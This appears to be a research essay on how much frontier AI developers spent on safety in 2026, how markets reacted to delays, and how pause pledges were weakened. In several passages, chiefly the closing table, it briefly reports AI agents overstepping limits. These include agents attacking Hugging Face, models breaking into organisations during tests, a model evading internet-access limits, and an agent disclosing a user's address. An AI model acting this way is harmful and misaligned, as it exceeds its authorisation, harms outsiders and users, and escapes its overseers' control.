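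One week is also a short sample. If a company starts a large training run on Monday, its safety share falls that week even if every safety experiment continues. Outsiders also have to trust how the company classifies its projects. Dean and Larsen want an auditor to check each disclosure, and the company to describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it says don't improve capability. They think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing power, the error could be larger than the total used for safety research.

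### Computing power that OpenAI says it moved

OpenAI's recent figures are hard to compare with Anthropic's because they describe changes. In August 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained why the company had slowed its training and said it had "shifted a lot of compute", according to an interview that Zvi quotes. Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, reportedly told MIT Technology Review in September that 5–10% of the company's computing power had moved to safety. If safety work had 3% before and gained 5–10% of the total, it would now have 8–13%. If the 5–10% refers only to research computing, the amount moved is smaller.

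OpenAI also introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work that summer. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI says it won't bill customers for this. The 20% applies only to that work, so if the system covered a tenth of OpenAI's computing, it would add 2% to the company's total.

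Taking chips away from a dangerous model doesn't necessarily give them to safety researchers. In August 2026, OpenAI moved its then unreleased model Astra into more secure environments because of its possible hacking abilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the computing power allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2% in the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in question, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

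### The promise of 20%

OpenAI made its best-known commitment to safety in July 2023, when it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new "Superalignment" team. The team, led by OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, had four years to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people.

The team never came close to receiving that much, and OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, according to people who spoke to Fortune (2024). Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither responded to Fortune. The team published an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

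Fortune relied on anonymous sources, but Leike made a similar complaint under his own name. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year into its planned four years of work.

In a post that August, covered by Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI*, Altman restated the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. The original promise was to one team studying one problem. The newer wording could include filtering harmful requests or testing products before release, so OpenAI could meet it without ever having given the original team what it was promised.

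Even the original promise was smaller than it sounds, because it was 20% of the computing power OpenAI had already secured in 2023. If that was 100 units, enough for one year, and the company's use then doubled annually, it would use 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 units over four years. The promise would give the team 20 of them, or 1.3%, whereas 20% of each year's computing power would come to 300 units.

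The broken promise is good evidence that safety researchers lost out when they competed with others at OpenAI for chips. It is weaker evidence about how much OpenAI spent on safety overall, since other teams also did safety work.

### People, papers and outside money

Counting people avoids some of these problems, but the result still depends on which work is classed as safety. Fortune (2024) reported that many of OpenAI's "AGI safety" researchers, who study how to stop a future AI from causing a catastrophe or escaping human control, had left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also left the company, estimated that their number had fallen from about 30 to 16. His estimate excluded people who work on privacy, bias or offensive output, so the total safety staff could have been much larger.

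The researcher Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety, with another 500 in related work such as policy. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to Zvi, but most of them aren't capability researchers, since the company also needs salespeople, lawyers and accountants. Anthropic later reassigned 100 or more employees to safety projects. They were about 2% of its staff, but would be a large addition to McAleese's 600.

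The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found that safety made up about 2% of AI research papers between 2017 and 2022. The number of safety papers rose by 315% over the same period. Paper counts are a worse measure of the balance between safety and capability work at frontier developers than at universities, because a company may publish its safety results and keep its capability results secret.

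Some safety work takes place outside the companies:

- **Britain:** the government gave an initial £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute.
- **United States:** Congress provided up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute in the 2024 financial year. The government later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- **Philanthropy:** Open Philanthropy, the largest private funder in the field, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in early 2025.

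These three sums add up to about $175 million. Sacra, an investment research company, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $107 million a day, so $175 million would have paid for less than two days.

The sums come from different years and cover different periods, so they don't add up to an annual budget for the field. A public institute can also do more than its budget suggests if companies give it free access to their models. OpenAI, for instance, agreed to let the American institute test its next model early, according to Windows Central. But such an institute can't train its own frontier model to study, and depends on the companies for whatever it examines.

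### One safety budget, four ratios

The apparent size of the imbalance depends heavily on what safety spending is divided by. Anthropic is the best company to test this on because it has published a safety share and its finances are partly public. It hasn't published how much money it spends on safety, and Wang and Soni found no such figure in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, so the safety budget below is an estimate.

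Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. If half of that went to research, and the sample week in July was typical, then research computing cost $9.4 billion, of which 6%, or about $560 million, went to safety.

Operating costs also have to be estimated. Zvi puts Anthropic's revenue at $35 billion for the year to September 2026 and $4.6 billion for 2025, so revenue for the nine months to September 2026 was between about $30 billion and $35 billion. Sacra reports an operating loss of $1.3 billion for the same nine months, so operating costs were around $34 billion.

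The four largest cloud and internet companies planned about $700 billion in capital spending for 2026, which comes to about $525 billion over nine months.

| Compared with | Amount | Ratio to $560 million |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research computing | $9.4 billion | 17:1 |
| All of Anthropic's computing | $18.8 billion | 33:1 |
| Anthropic's operating costs | $34 billion | 60:1 |
| Capital spending by the four companies | $525 billion | 940:1 |

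The same safety budget is about 56 times smaller as a share of capital spending than as a share of research computing. If only a third of Anthropic's computing went to research, the budget would be about $380 million. Its ratio to research computing would stay the same, and the other ratios would rise by half.

The comparison with research computing is the most informative about Anthropic's priorities, because a chip used for capability research could have been used for safety research instead. The 60:1 ratio based on operating costs exaggerates the imbalance, because those costs include serving customers, which isn't capability research, and salaries, which the $560 million leaves out.

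Capital spending is the worst of the four comparisons because it sets one company's safety work against everyone's data centres, most of which serve other purposes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at 20–30% that year. The comparison also sets data centres that last for years against a safety budget that pays for one year's work.

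### Why people quote both 100:1 and 10,000:1

Many people say the world spends 100 times as much on making AI more capable as on making it safe, and others say 10,000 times. Both claims can be based on real numbers. Compared with $700 billion of capital spending, a ratio of 100 to 1 means safety gets $7 billion a year, and 10,000 to 1 means it gets $70 million.

A figure of $70 million is plausible for grants to independent researchers. It can't include the safety work companies do themselves, because Anthropic's safety computing alone would cost about $750 million a year on the assumptions above. Reaching $7 billion would take about nine times that much, which probably means counting salaries, other developers' spending, and ordinary product safety such as content filters. A much smaller safety budget could also give a ratio of 100:1 if it were compared with developers' operating costs instead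 of their capital spending.

A ratio of 10,000:1 can fairly describe how little money independent safety research receives, but it poorly describes how frontier developers divide their own budgets. Such a ratio is hard to interpret without the two amounts behind it.

### Does a small share mean neglect?

Some safety research needs skilled people more than it needs chips, as Anthropic itself points out. A researcher can spend a month working out why a safeguard might fail and use almost no computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula for how fast AI software improves:

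progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If safety research followed the same formula, doubling its computing power would speed it up by only 37%, while doubling both its computing power and its labour, which here includes work by AI, would double its speed. Nobody has shown that safety research follows this formula. But the formula illustrates why the share of computing a company gives to safety could understate its safety effort if it had a large safety staff, or overstate it if the safety team had too few people to use its chips.

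Some projects are also very cheap. In April 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which nine AI agents worked on an open-ended safety problem. They achieved 97% of the possible improvement using about $18,000 of computing power, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Two human researchers achieved 23% in a week. The estimated $560 million would pay for about 31,000 such projects. However, the agents' problem had a measurable score, and it is much harder to score whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody has tested. The Next Web calls Anthropic's evidence about AI research preliminary.

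The Superalignment team is a counterexample because it had well-known researchers but still said it lacked chips. Experiments on the most capable models are expensive, and only a developer can run them.

Lack of money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to more safety work at Anthropic. In its prospectus, the company describes safety efforts as "resource-intensive" and says it must divide limited funds between computing power, staff and safety. Zvi notes that it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026. Much of that is already needed for cloud computing, to which Anthropic has committed about $450 billion over the next seven to ten years. But doubling the estimated safety budget for nine months would have taken less than half a per cent of the $131 billion.

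Chips are harder to get than money. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in 2026 that there won't be enough computing power in the world to meet demand. According to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*, he suggested that if the leading developers improve at similar rates, the one with the most computing power will win. An executive who believes this will see every chip given to safety as reducing the company's chance of winning. That would explain why OpenAI announced a large commitment and then refused the requests that came with it.

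Counting safety work that also improves products would make a company's safety share look larger, but it wouldn't show that the company had paid for safeguards that mainly protect outsiders. A single percentage for "safety" doesn't separate these two kinds of work, however carefully the company calculates it.

Whether 6% is too little depends on how much danger extra spending would remove, as in Jones's model. Some people who want AI development to slow down suggest much higher shares. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as one option, that companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for safety work that outsiders can inspect. That would leave at most 5% for capability research and everything else. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company, the share for safety research would have to rise about sixfold, from 4% to 25%.

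### Is the safety share rising?

Spending on safety can grow rapidly even as its share of research falls. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose 4.3-fold, from $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $18.8 billion in the same period of 2026. If research kept the same share of that total and safety's share of research fell from 10% to 6%, spending on safety computing would still have grown 2.6-fold, faster than almost any ordinary research budget. Spending on capability computing would have grown 4.5-fold, so safety would have fallen further behind.

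Under the same assumption, Anthropic's spending on safety computing grew over that year unless safety's share started above about 26%. A share that high would be surprising, so the spending very probably grew. Part of the increase may reflect higher prices, since Sacra reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of unusually expensive short-term computing in 2026.

It is unknown whether the share going to safety is rising or falling. Anthropic's published figure covers only one week. At OpenAI, the number of AGI safety researchers fell in 2024 and executives say computing power moved to safety in 2026, but staff numbers and computing power can't be combined into one trend. The Georgetown data show growth in safety papers only up to 2022, before most of the recent spending on AI began.

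Anthropic says it will keep publishing its measurements and expects them to change if companies agree to pace development. A second figure calculated in the same way would be the first real evidence of a trend at a frontier developer. It would need to cover more than a week, because starting or ending one large training run could shift the share more than a policy change would.

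## Whether customers, investors and insurers reward restraint

A company loses sales when it delays a model or moves chips from capability work to safety work. For restraint to pay, someone has to offset that loss. Customers might pay the company more, investors might accept slower growth, or insurers might charge lower premiums.

Customers, investors and insurers could each be rewarding one of three things: reliability, meaning that the product does what the buyer asked; the company's reputation for safety; or actual delay.

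There is good evidence that customers pay for products that serve them well. It is less clear whether a reputation for safety brings in sales, and there is hardly any evidence that anyone pays for delay.

### What Anthropic told its investors

In November 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to list on a stock exchange, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Anthropic's prospectus is useful evidence of what earns it money, because investors can sue a company that misleads them.

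In a draft that Wang and Soni saw in September, Anthropic wrote that building reliable, trustworthy and secure AI is a collective responsibility and "that the market will reward it". It also said that the returns on its safety investments were unclear. It explained that new models drive usage and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. These statements are consistent if the market rewards reliability, but they are hard to reconcile with a market that rewards delaying releases.

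More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If the company released nothing for six months, all of its revenue would have to come from models at least that old, which now bring in less than a fifth. Some customers would keep using them, but rivals would be selling newer ones. Anthropic also concedes that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to The New Republic (2026), which quotes the public version of October.

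Zvi concluded from that version that Anthropic plays down its willingness to pay for safety. On his reading, the company presents pacing as something the whole industry must do together, and says it will lose to its rivals unless its AI helps to build the next models. Anthropic did delay a model on its own five weeks after publishing the prospectus, but it had not promised people who bought shares in the sale that it would slow down alone. Their demand for the shares is therefore weak evidence of how they value restraint.

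### What moved the valuation

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November and raised $81.3 billion. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that a private placement brought in another $26 billion, and that investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were available. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day and closed at $97.17.

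In early October, prospective investors thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion, according to The Paypers. They lowered their estimate to $1.4–1.5 trillion after a briefing on the company's finances later that month, and to $1.2–1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4% on 5 November. Amodei's essay calling for the industry to slow down had come out on 12 September, about three weeks before the highest estimate. So the essay doesn't seem to have frightened investors much, whereas news about growth and the wider market did. However, the essay had committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, but not to slowing down by itself.

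A reputation for safety among experts doesn't seem to have mattered much to investors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that days before Anthropic's listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day trading began, but the shares still closed 17% above the offer price. Investors may not have believed the critics, or may not have cared.

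Analysts who recommend Anthropic's shares mostly talk about growth. Rob Oliver of the investment bank Baird told clients to "own the leader". MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026) reports that his reasons included the company's popularity with businesses and the rapid adoption of new models that often top AI leaderboards. An investor who buys for these reasons is rewarding Anthropic for capability.

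Shareholders who dislike a delay can't easily prevent one. Zvi explains that a single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares the company issues. Outside investors can still sell, and a lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and to pay staff in shares. The founders also own about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, so every 1% fall from that price would cost them about $1.5 billion.

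### The rise of 30 November

On Monday 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI reports that the shares rose $14.57, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45. On its face, the rise strongly supports the view that markets reward restraint.

Economists usually test such a claim with an event study. They use months of earlier prices to estimate how a share normally moves with the market, and then calculate how much of the day's change the market doesn't explain:

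unexplained return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's average daily return when the market is flat, and β is how strongly the share responds to the market. The Nasdaq index rose 1.45% that day. If α were zero and Anthropic's shares normally moved twice as much as the index, the market would account for 2.9 percentage points of the shares' rise and leave 13 unexplained. The economist would then ask whether an unexplained rise of that size is unusual for this share.

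Nobody could tell in this case whether investors were rewarding restraint. It was the share's seventh day of trading, so there were only five earlier close-to-close changes to compare it with. The price had fallen as low as $73.85 the week before, 24% below its first close. The share had also risen by a double-digit percentage in the previous session, according to CNBC figures in AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), before Anthropic had announced any delay.

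A longer history of prices would still not separate the delay from other news:

- **Encryption:** there were rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and Reuters reported on Monday that the company had found weaknesses in a method designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic confirmed a finding the next day but said it had no practical consequences for today's security systems, according to Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*.
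- **Other AI shares:** Alphabet rose 7.4% and the chipmaker Micron 6.7%, according to 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, a Korean market report.
- **Bargain hunting:** the same report suggests that buyers were drawn in because the shares had fallen below the offer price the week before.
- **Index funds:** MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global ones, so funds that copy those indexes would have to buy the shares. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* lists this as good news for the price.
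- **Sales:** MarketBeat also cites an analyst's estimate that annualised revenue could reach $89.1 billion by December, up from $81 billion at the end of October.

Of these, the encryption story is the hardest to reconcile with the optimistic reading, because if it moved the price, investors were rewarding a new capability on the same day they seemed to reward restraint.

Nolan reports that the shares opened about 7% higher after the announcement. Investors usually react quickly to news they can read before trading starts, so the delay probably explains little of the further rise during the day. Other causes could also explain some or all of the opening jump.

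Opinions at the time were divided. 정 mentions analysts who thought the safety measures had increased trust in the company. MarketBeat's automated summary classed the delay as bad news. Ygal Arounian, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, expected no material effect on revenue. He thought investors already allowed for short delays because of Anthropic's track record, but said longer ones could change that.

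Arounian's view makes sense because a six-week delay would cost Anthropic little relative to its size. If the delay permanently lost the company $5 billion in sales, nearly 30% of its third-quarter revenue, the loss would equal about 0.35% of its $1.42 trillion market value, or 37 cents a share. Nobody could detect that in a share price that moved by more than $14. Only a lasting loss of Anthropic's lead would lower the price enough to notice.

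Investors might also welcome a delay for reasons unrelated to safety. Chips that aren't training a model can serve paying customers, and Anthropic must pay for most of its computing capacity even when it goes unused. A company that volunteers to wait may also look confident of its lead.

Rivals' share prices don't show whether investors approved of the delay. Alphabet's shares rose, which could mean that investors expected Anthropic to lose its lead to rivals such as Google DeepMind, which Alphabet owns. But Alphabet also owns part of Anthropic, so its shares could have risen because investors approved of the delay.

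The rise is slight evidence against the idea that investors sell shares in any company that mentions slowing down. The delay could still have lowered the price by a few per cent while other news raised it by more. A better test would be a longer delay, announced on a day with little other news, by a company whose shares have traded for at least a year. Anthropic may provide part of such a test in January, since it has said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety.

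### What customers pay for

Customers can choose among many models, including open ones that anyone can download. The developer platform Vercel found that open models handled more than half of its text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the money spent there, according to Yeni Şafak. If Anthropic handled all the remaining traffic, its customers paid nearly twice as much per unit of text as everyone else on the platform, and even more if it handled less.

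Businesses will pay much more for a model they prefer. Reliability is probably part of the reason, but Anthropic's models were also more capable than most open ones, and Vercel's figures don't separate the two effects.

Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* notes that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising safety. Its model Claude has some claim to that reputation. In a March 2026 test of ten chatbots by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, cited by The New Republic, Claude was one of only two that consistently refused to help plan violent attacks, and the only one that actively tried to talk the user out of it. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $2.5 billion a year earlier. Such refusals evidently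 don't ruin a company, and they lose it very little revenue because hardly any paying customers want help with an attack.

Customers who cared a great deal about whether AI harms outsiders would leave a company whose AI had done so. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, yet OpenAI told investors that autumn that its growth had accelerated since it launched its model GPT-6 Astra. The claim comes from a Reuters source cited by The Paypers, and OpenAI had an interest in making it while raising money. Anthropic's growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. OpenAI had cut some prices by 80% in July, so safety may have had nothing to do with either change. Still, any customers who left over the attack were too few to stop OpenAI from growing.

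Consumers seem at least as forgiving. Meta's AI agent Muse topped Apple's list of popular apps within days of its launch in September. The New Republic describes a reported case in which Muse accepted a low offer for something a user was selling and gave the buyer the user's home address without telling the user. This failure of reliability hurt the customer himself. Most people presumably downloaded the app before hearing of such cases, so its popularity shows that they didn't wait to find out whether it was reliable.

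A company's reputation also depends on its rivals. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry and cause a public backlash.

If models become equally capable, as Anthropic warns they might, customers may start to choose by reputation, which could make safety more valuable to sellers. But price competition would also reduce the profits that could pay for a delay. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September, and a Chinese rival, Moonshot, sells a model for half the new price.

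### A safeguard that customers disliked

The clearest evidence of how customers respond to a safeguard that burdens them comes from a dispute over data retention. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would keep all prompts to and answers from its most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, for 30 days to detect new kinds of cyberattack. The policy would mainly benefit the targets of those attacks, while the burden would fall on customers with secrets to protect, such as banks and law firms.

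According to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic wrote at the time that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. Customers complained on social media. OpenAI, by contrast, offers to keep none of eligible customers' data, and is testing a system that would hide their requests even from OpenAI.

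Anthropic softened the rule in November, according to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026). Business customers must still keep the data for 30 days, but they can now store it on their own cloud services and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software periodically scans the data for signs of an attack. If it finds any, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but only the customer can read the conversation and decide how to respond.

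This is probably a good compromise when a thief has broken into an honest customer's account, because the customer wants to catch the thief. It is weaker when the customer is the attacker, because Anthropic would know that something was wrong but couldn't read the evidence.

It is unclear how many sales the original rule cost Anthropic. Zvi lists it among several possible reasons for the weak third quarter, along with unpopular Opus models, a strong rival in Astra and seasonal effects. But Anthropic took the complaints seriously enough to design a replacement with more than 100 of its customers. Competition pushed Anthropic towards a version of the safeguard that customers found less intrusive, and no rival copied the strict one. We would expect this if customers reward measures that protect them but resist paying for measures that protect other people.

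### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic also refused to let a customer, the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The department labelled the company a supply chain risk.

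The refusal counts as restraint because Anthropic gave up revenue for what it saw as safety, though the refusal didn't slow the development of any model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and called the government's response retaliation, but that a divided appeals court upheld the label in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

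The government's boycott didn't stop other customers from buying. Reported growth rates imply that Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, just after the dispute became public. Growth on this scale probably came mainly from businesses that wanted AI to write software, though some people may have chosen Claude because they admired the refusal. Anthropic warns investors that, whatever the courts decide, the dispute may lead customers to delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

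The risk is greater because Anthropic depends on a few large buyers. Two customers provide about a fifth of its revenue, and The New Republic says they are widely believed to be Microsoft and SpaceX, which owns xAI, an Anthropic rival. A few companies of this size could punish or reward Anthropic far more effectively than millions of individual users, and Microsoft and SpaceX both have reasons to consider their own AI products as well as safety.

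### Insurance and the courts

Insurers could in principle reward delay directly, because they charge according to risk. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and a three-month delay would halve the chance. Full insurance would cost at least $1 billion a year, so the delay would save the developer about $500 million. If insurers covered only the first $2 billion of damage, the premium would be around $20 million and the delay would save $10 million. If the policy excluded harm from AI, the delay would save nothing on insurance.

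Anthropic's position seems closer to the second or third case. It told investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. According to CBS News, the company also said insurers might lack the expertise, since they have never had to write policies for such risks. If insurers can't estimate a risk, they can't offer a fair discount to developers that reduce it.

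Without insurance, a developer has to pay for any damage itself, which could make it more careful if it expects a court to make it pay. Anthropic raised $107.3 billion in its share sale, so a victim could now recover far more from it than from a small startup. But that sum is less than the damage Amodei fears from a swarm of AI agents, and Anthropic has already committed to spend several times what it raised on computing.

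Courts have made Anthropic pay for some harm. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, it paid the first $450 million of a copyright settlement in August 2026. That is less than three days of its third-quarter revenue, and the case did not concern dangerous AI. The case also involved identifiable victims and harm that had already happened, both of which may be missing when a company skips a test and nothing goes wrong.

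Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. If a court made developers pay for creating a danger, rather than for the damage that follows, delay could save them money even if no disaster happened.

So far, the threat of lawsuits has had a more visible effect on what developers write than on when they train models. Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, while SpaceX's devotes 38 of more than 250. Companies that sell shares in the United States must disclose their risks, and thorough warnings help protect them if investors later sue. Amodei, however, described the November delay as a way to hold Anthropic to a higher standard of safety, and said no particular incident had prompted it. He may have had future lawsuits in mind, but there is no public sign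 that he did.

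## What companies did when safety conflicted with speed

OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed models for safety more than once in 2026, although customers, investors and insurers gave AI companies little reason to do so. By then, both had weakened their written promises to stop if a model became too dangerous.

### Promises to stop

A company can promise to halt a model's release, its development or both. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set conditions for halting release, and eight set conditions for halting development. OpenAI's framework includes both kinds of condition. It requires strong safeguards before release if a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. It also requires safeguards during development if the model could help an expert create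 a highly dangerous new one, since such a model could do harm before its release.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If it has a lead, it delays only until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses the lead.

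Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead of its rivals and needs five months to make a dangerous model safe. Under the old promise, it would have waited five months. Under the new policy, it can carry on after two, and with no lead it wouldn't have to wait. So the policy requires the most restraint when waiting would least harm Anthropic's competitive position, and none in a close race, when Dafoe's slope is likely to be steepest.

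There is a reasonable case for this change. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, waiting longer doesn't prevent the danger, and it may let a less careful company take the lead. But this assumes that the rival would act the same way whatever Anthropic did. A rival that expected Anthropic to stop might have slowed down too. If every company adopted the same policy, only the leader would ever pause, and for no longer than its lead.

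Anthropic had already weakened an earlier promise. In 2023, it promised to define each level of its safety standards by the time its models reached the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published in May 2025, reports that Anthropic put level-three protections on Claude Opus 4 because the model might help novices build biological weapons, but released it before publishing everything it had promised for level four. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and later added that it had defined which abilities would trigger level four. But its policy still lacked the detailed tests for early warning signs that it had promised. Writing those tests first might have delayed the release, although Obsolete doesn't show that competition caused the change.

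The competition clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company lower its own safety requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

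The reasoning is that a safeguard prevents less harm once criminals can get the same help elsewhere. If a free model already explains how to make a particular poison, blocking that explanation in OpenAI's model would stop few poisoners while hindering legitimate chemists. The reasoning is weaker for dangers that add up, because a second model without safeguards could let hackers attack more targets at once. The last condition prevents an unlimited race to the bottom, but it lets the least careful developer determine how far OpenAI may lower its safeguards.

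By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Some made the pledges in their safety rules depend on how competitors behave, which is good evidence for the structural view.

### How outsiders scored the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded nine companies in July 2026. It collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas and sent each company a survey. Seven researchers and governance experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). In the table, "existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for preventing a catastrophe from highly advanced AI.

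| Company | Score | Overall grade | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Four companies had lower overall grades than in the previous edition, from winter 2025: OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek. Only Meta's grade rose.

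These scores mostly measure safety work and openness, not restraint. A company could raise its score by publishing a better whistleblowing policy without delaying anything. Returning the survey is one of the indicators, and the five companies that returned it are the top five in the table, so some of the low scores may be partly due to not returning it. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, so companies can lose marks for disagreeing with the people who run the index.

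The reviewers described the weakened pledges to pause as a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks generally. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive attached heavy conditions when they endorsed the option of a pause in 2026, and that none of them offered to pause first. Several companies in several countries would have to stop at the same time, on identical terms that others could verify.

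*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. The scores were based only on public information, so a company with good security could score zero if it kept its measures secret. None of the commitments required a company to delay a model, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that a company would do so for safety.

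### Pauses, delays and withheld models in 2026

Several entries in the table below involve reinforcement learning, a stage after pre-training in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds.

| Date | Company and trigger | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–June | Anthropic: Mythos could find and exploit unknown software flaws | General release of Mythos | Internal use and limited outside access | About four months |
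| August | Anthropic: its models had broken into three organisations during tests | External hacking tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Other training | Several weeks |
| August | OpenAI: its agents had attacked Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning for models due for release, and the largest planned training run | Work on less capable models | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August |
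| September | OpenAI: a model in training got round limits on internet access | Training, testing and tool use for the most capable models | Work on less capable models | End date unclear |
| 28 September | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority in tests | The release planned for October | Development of a successor | GPT-6.2 Astra was out by early December |
| 30 September | Google: testing of Gemini 4 Argon was unfinished | General release | Access for selected users | At least until late October |
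| Autumn | Anthropic: its filters against misuse were not good enough | General release of new frontier models | Updates to Mythos and Fable | Until the filters improve |
| November–January | Anthropic: a higher safety standard, with no incident | Pre-training of the next model | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks |

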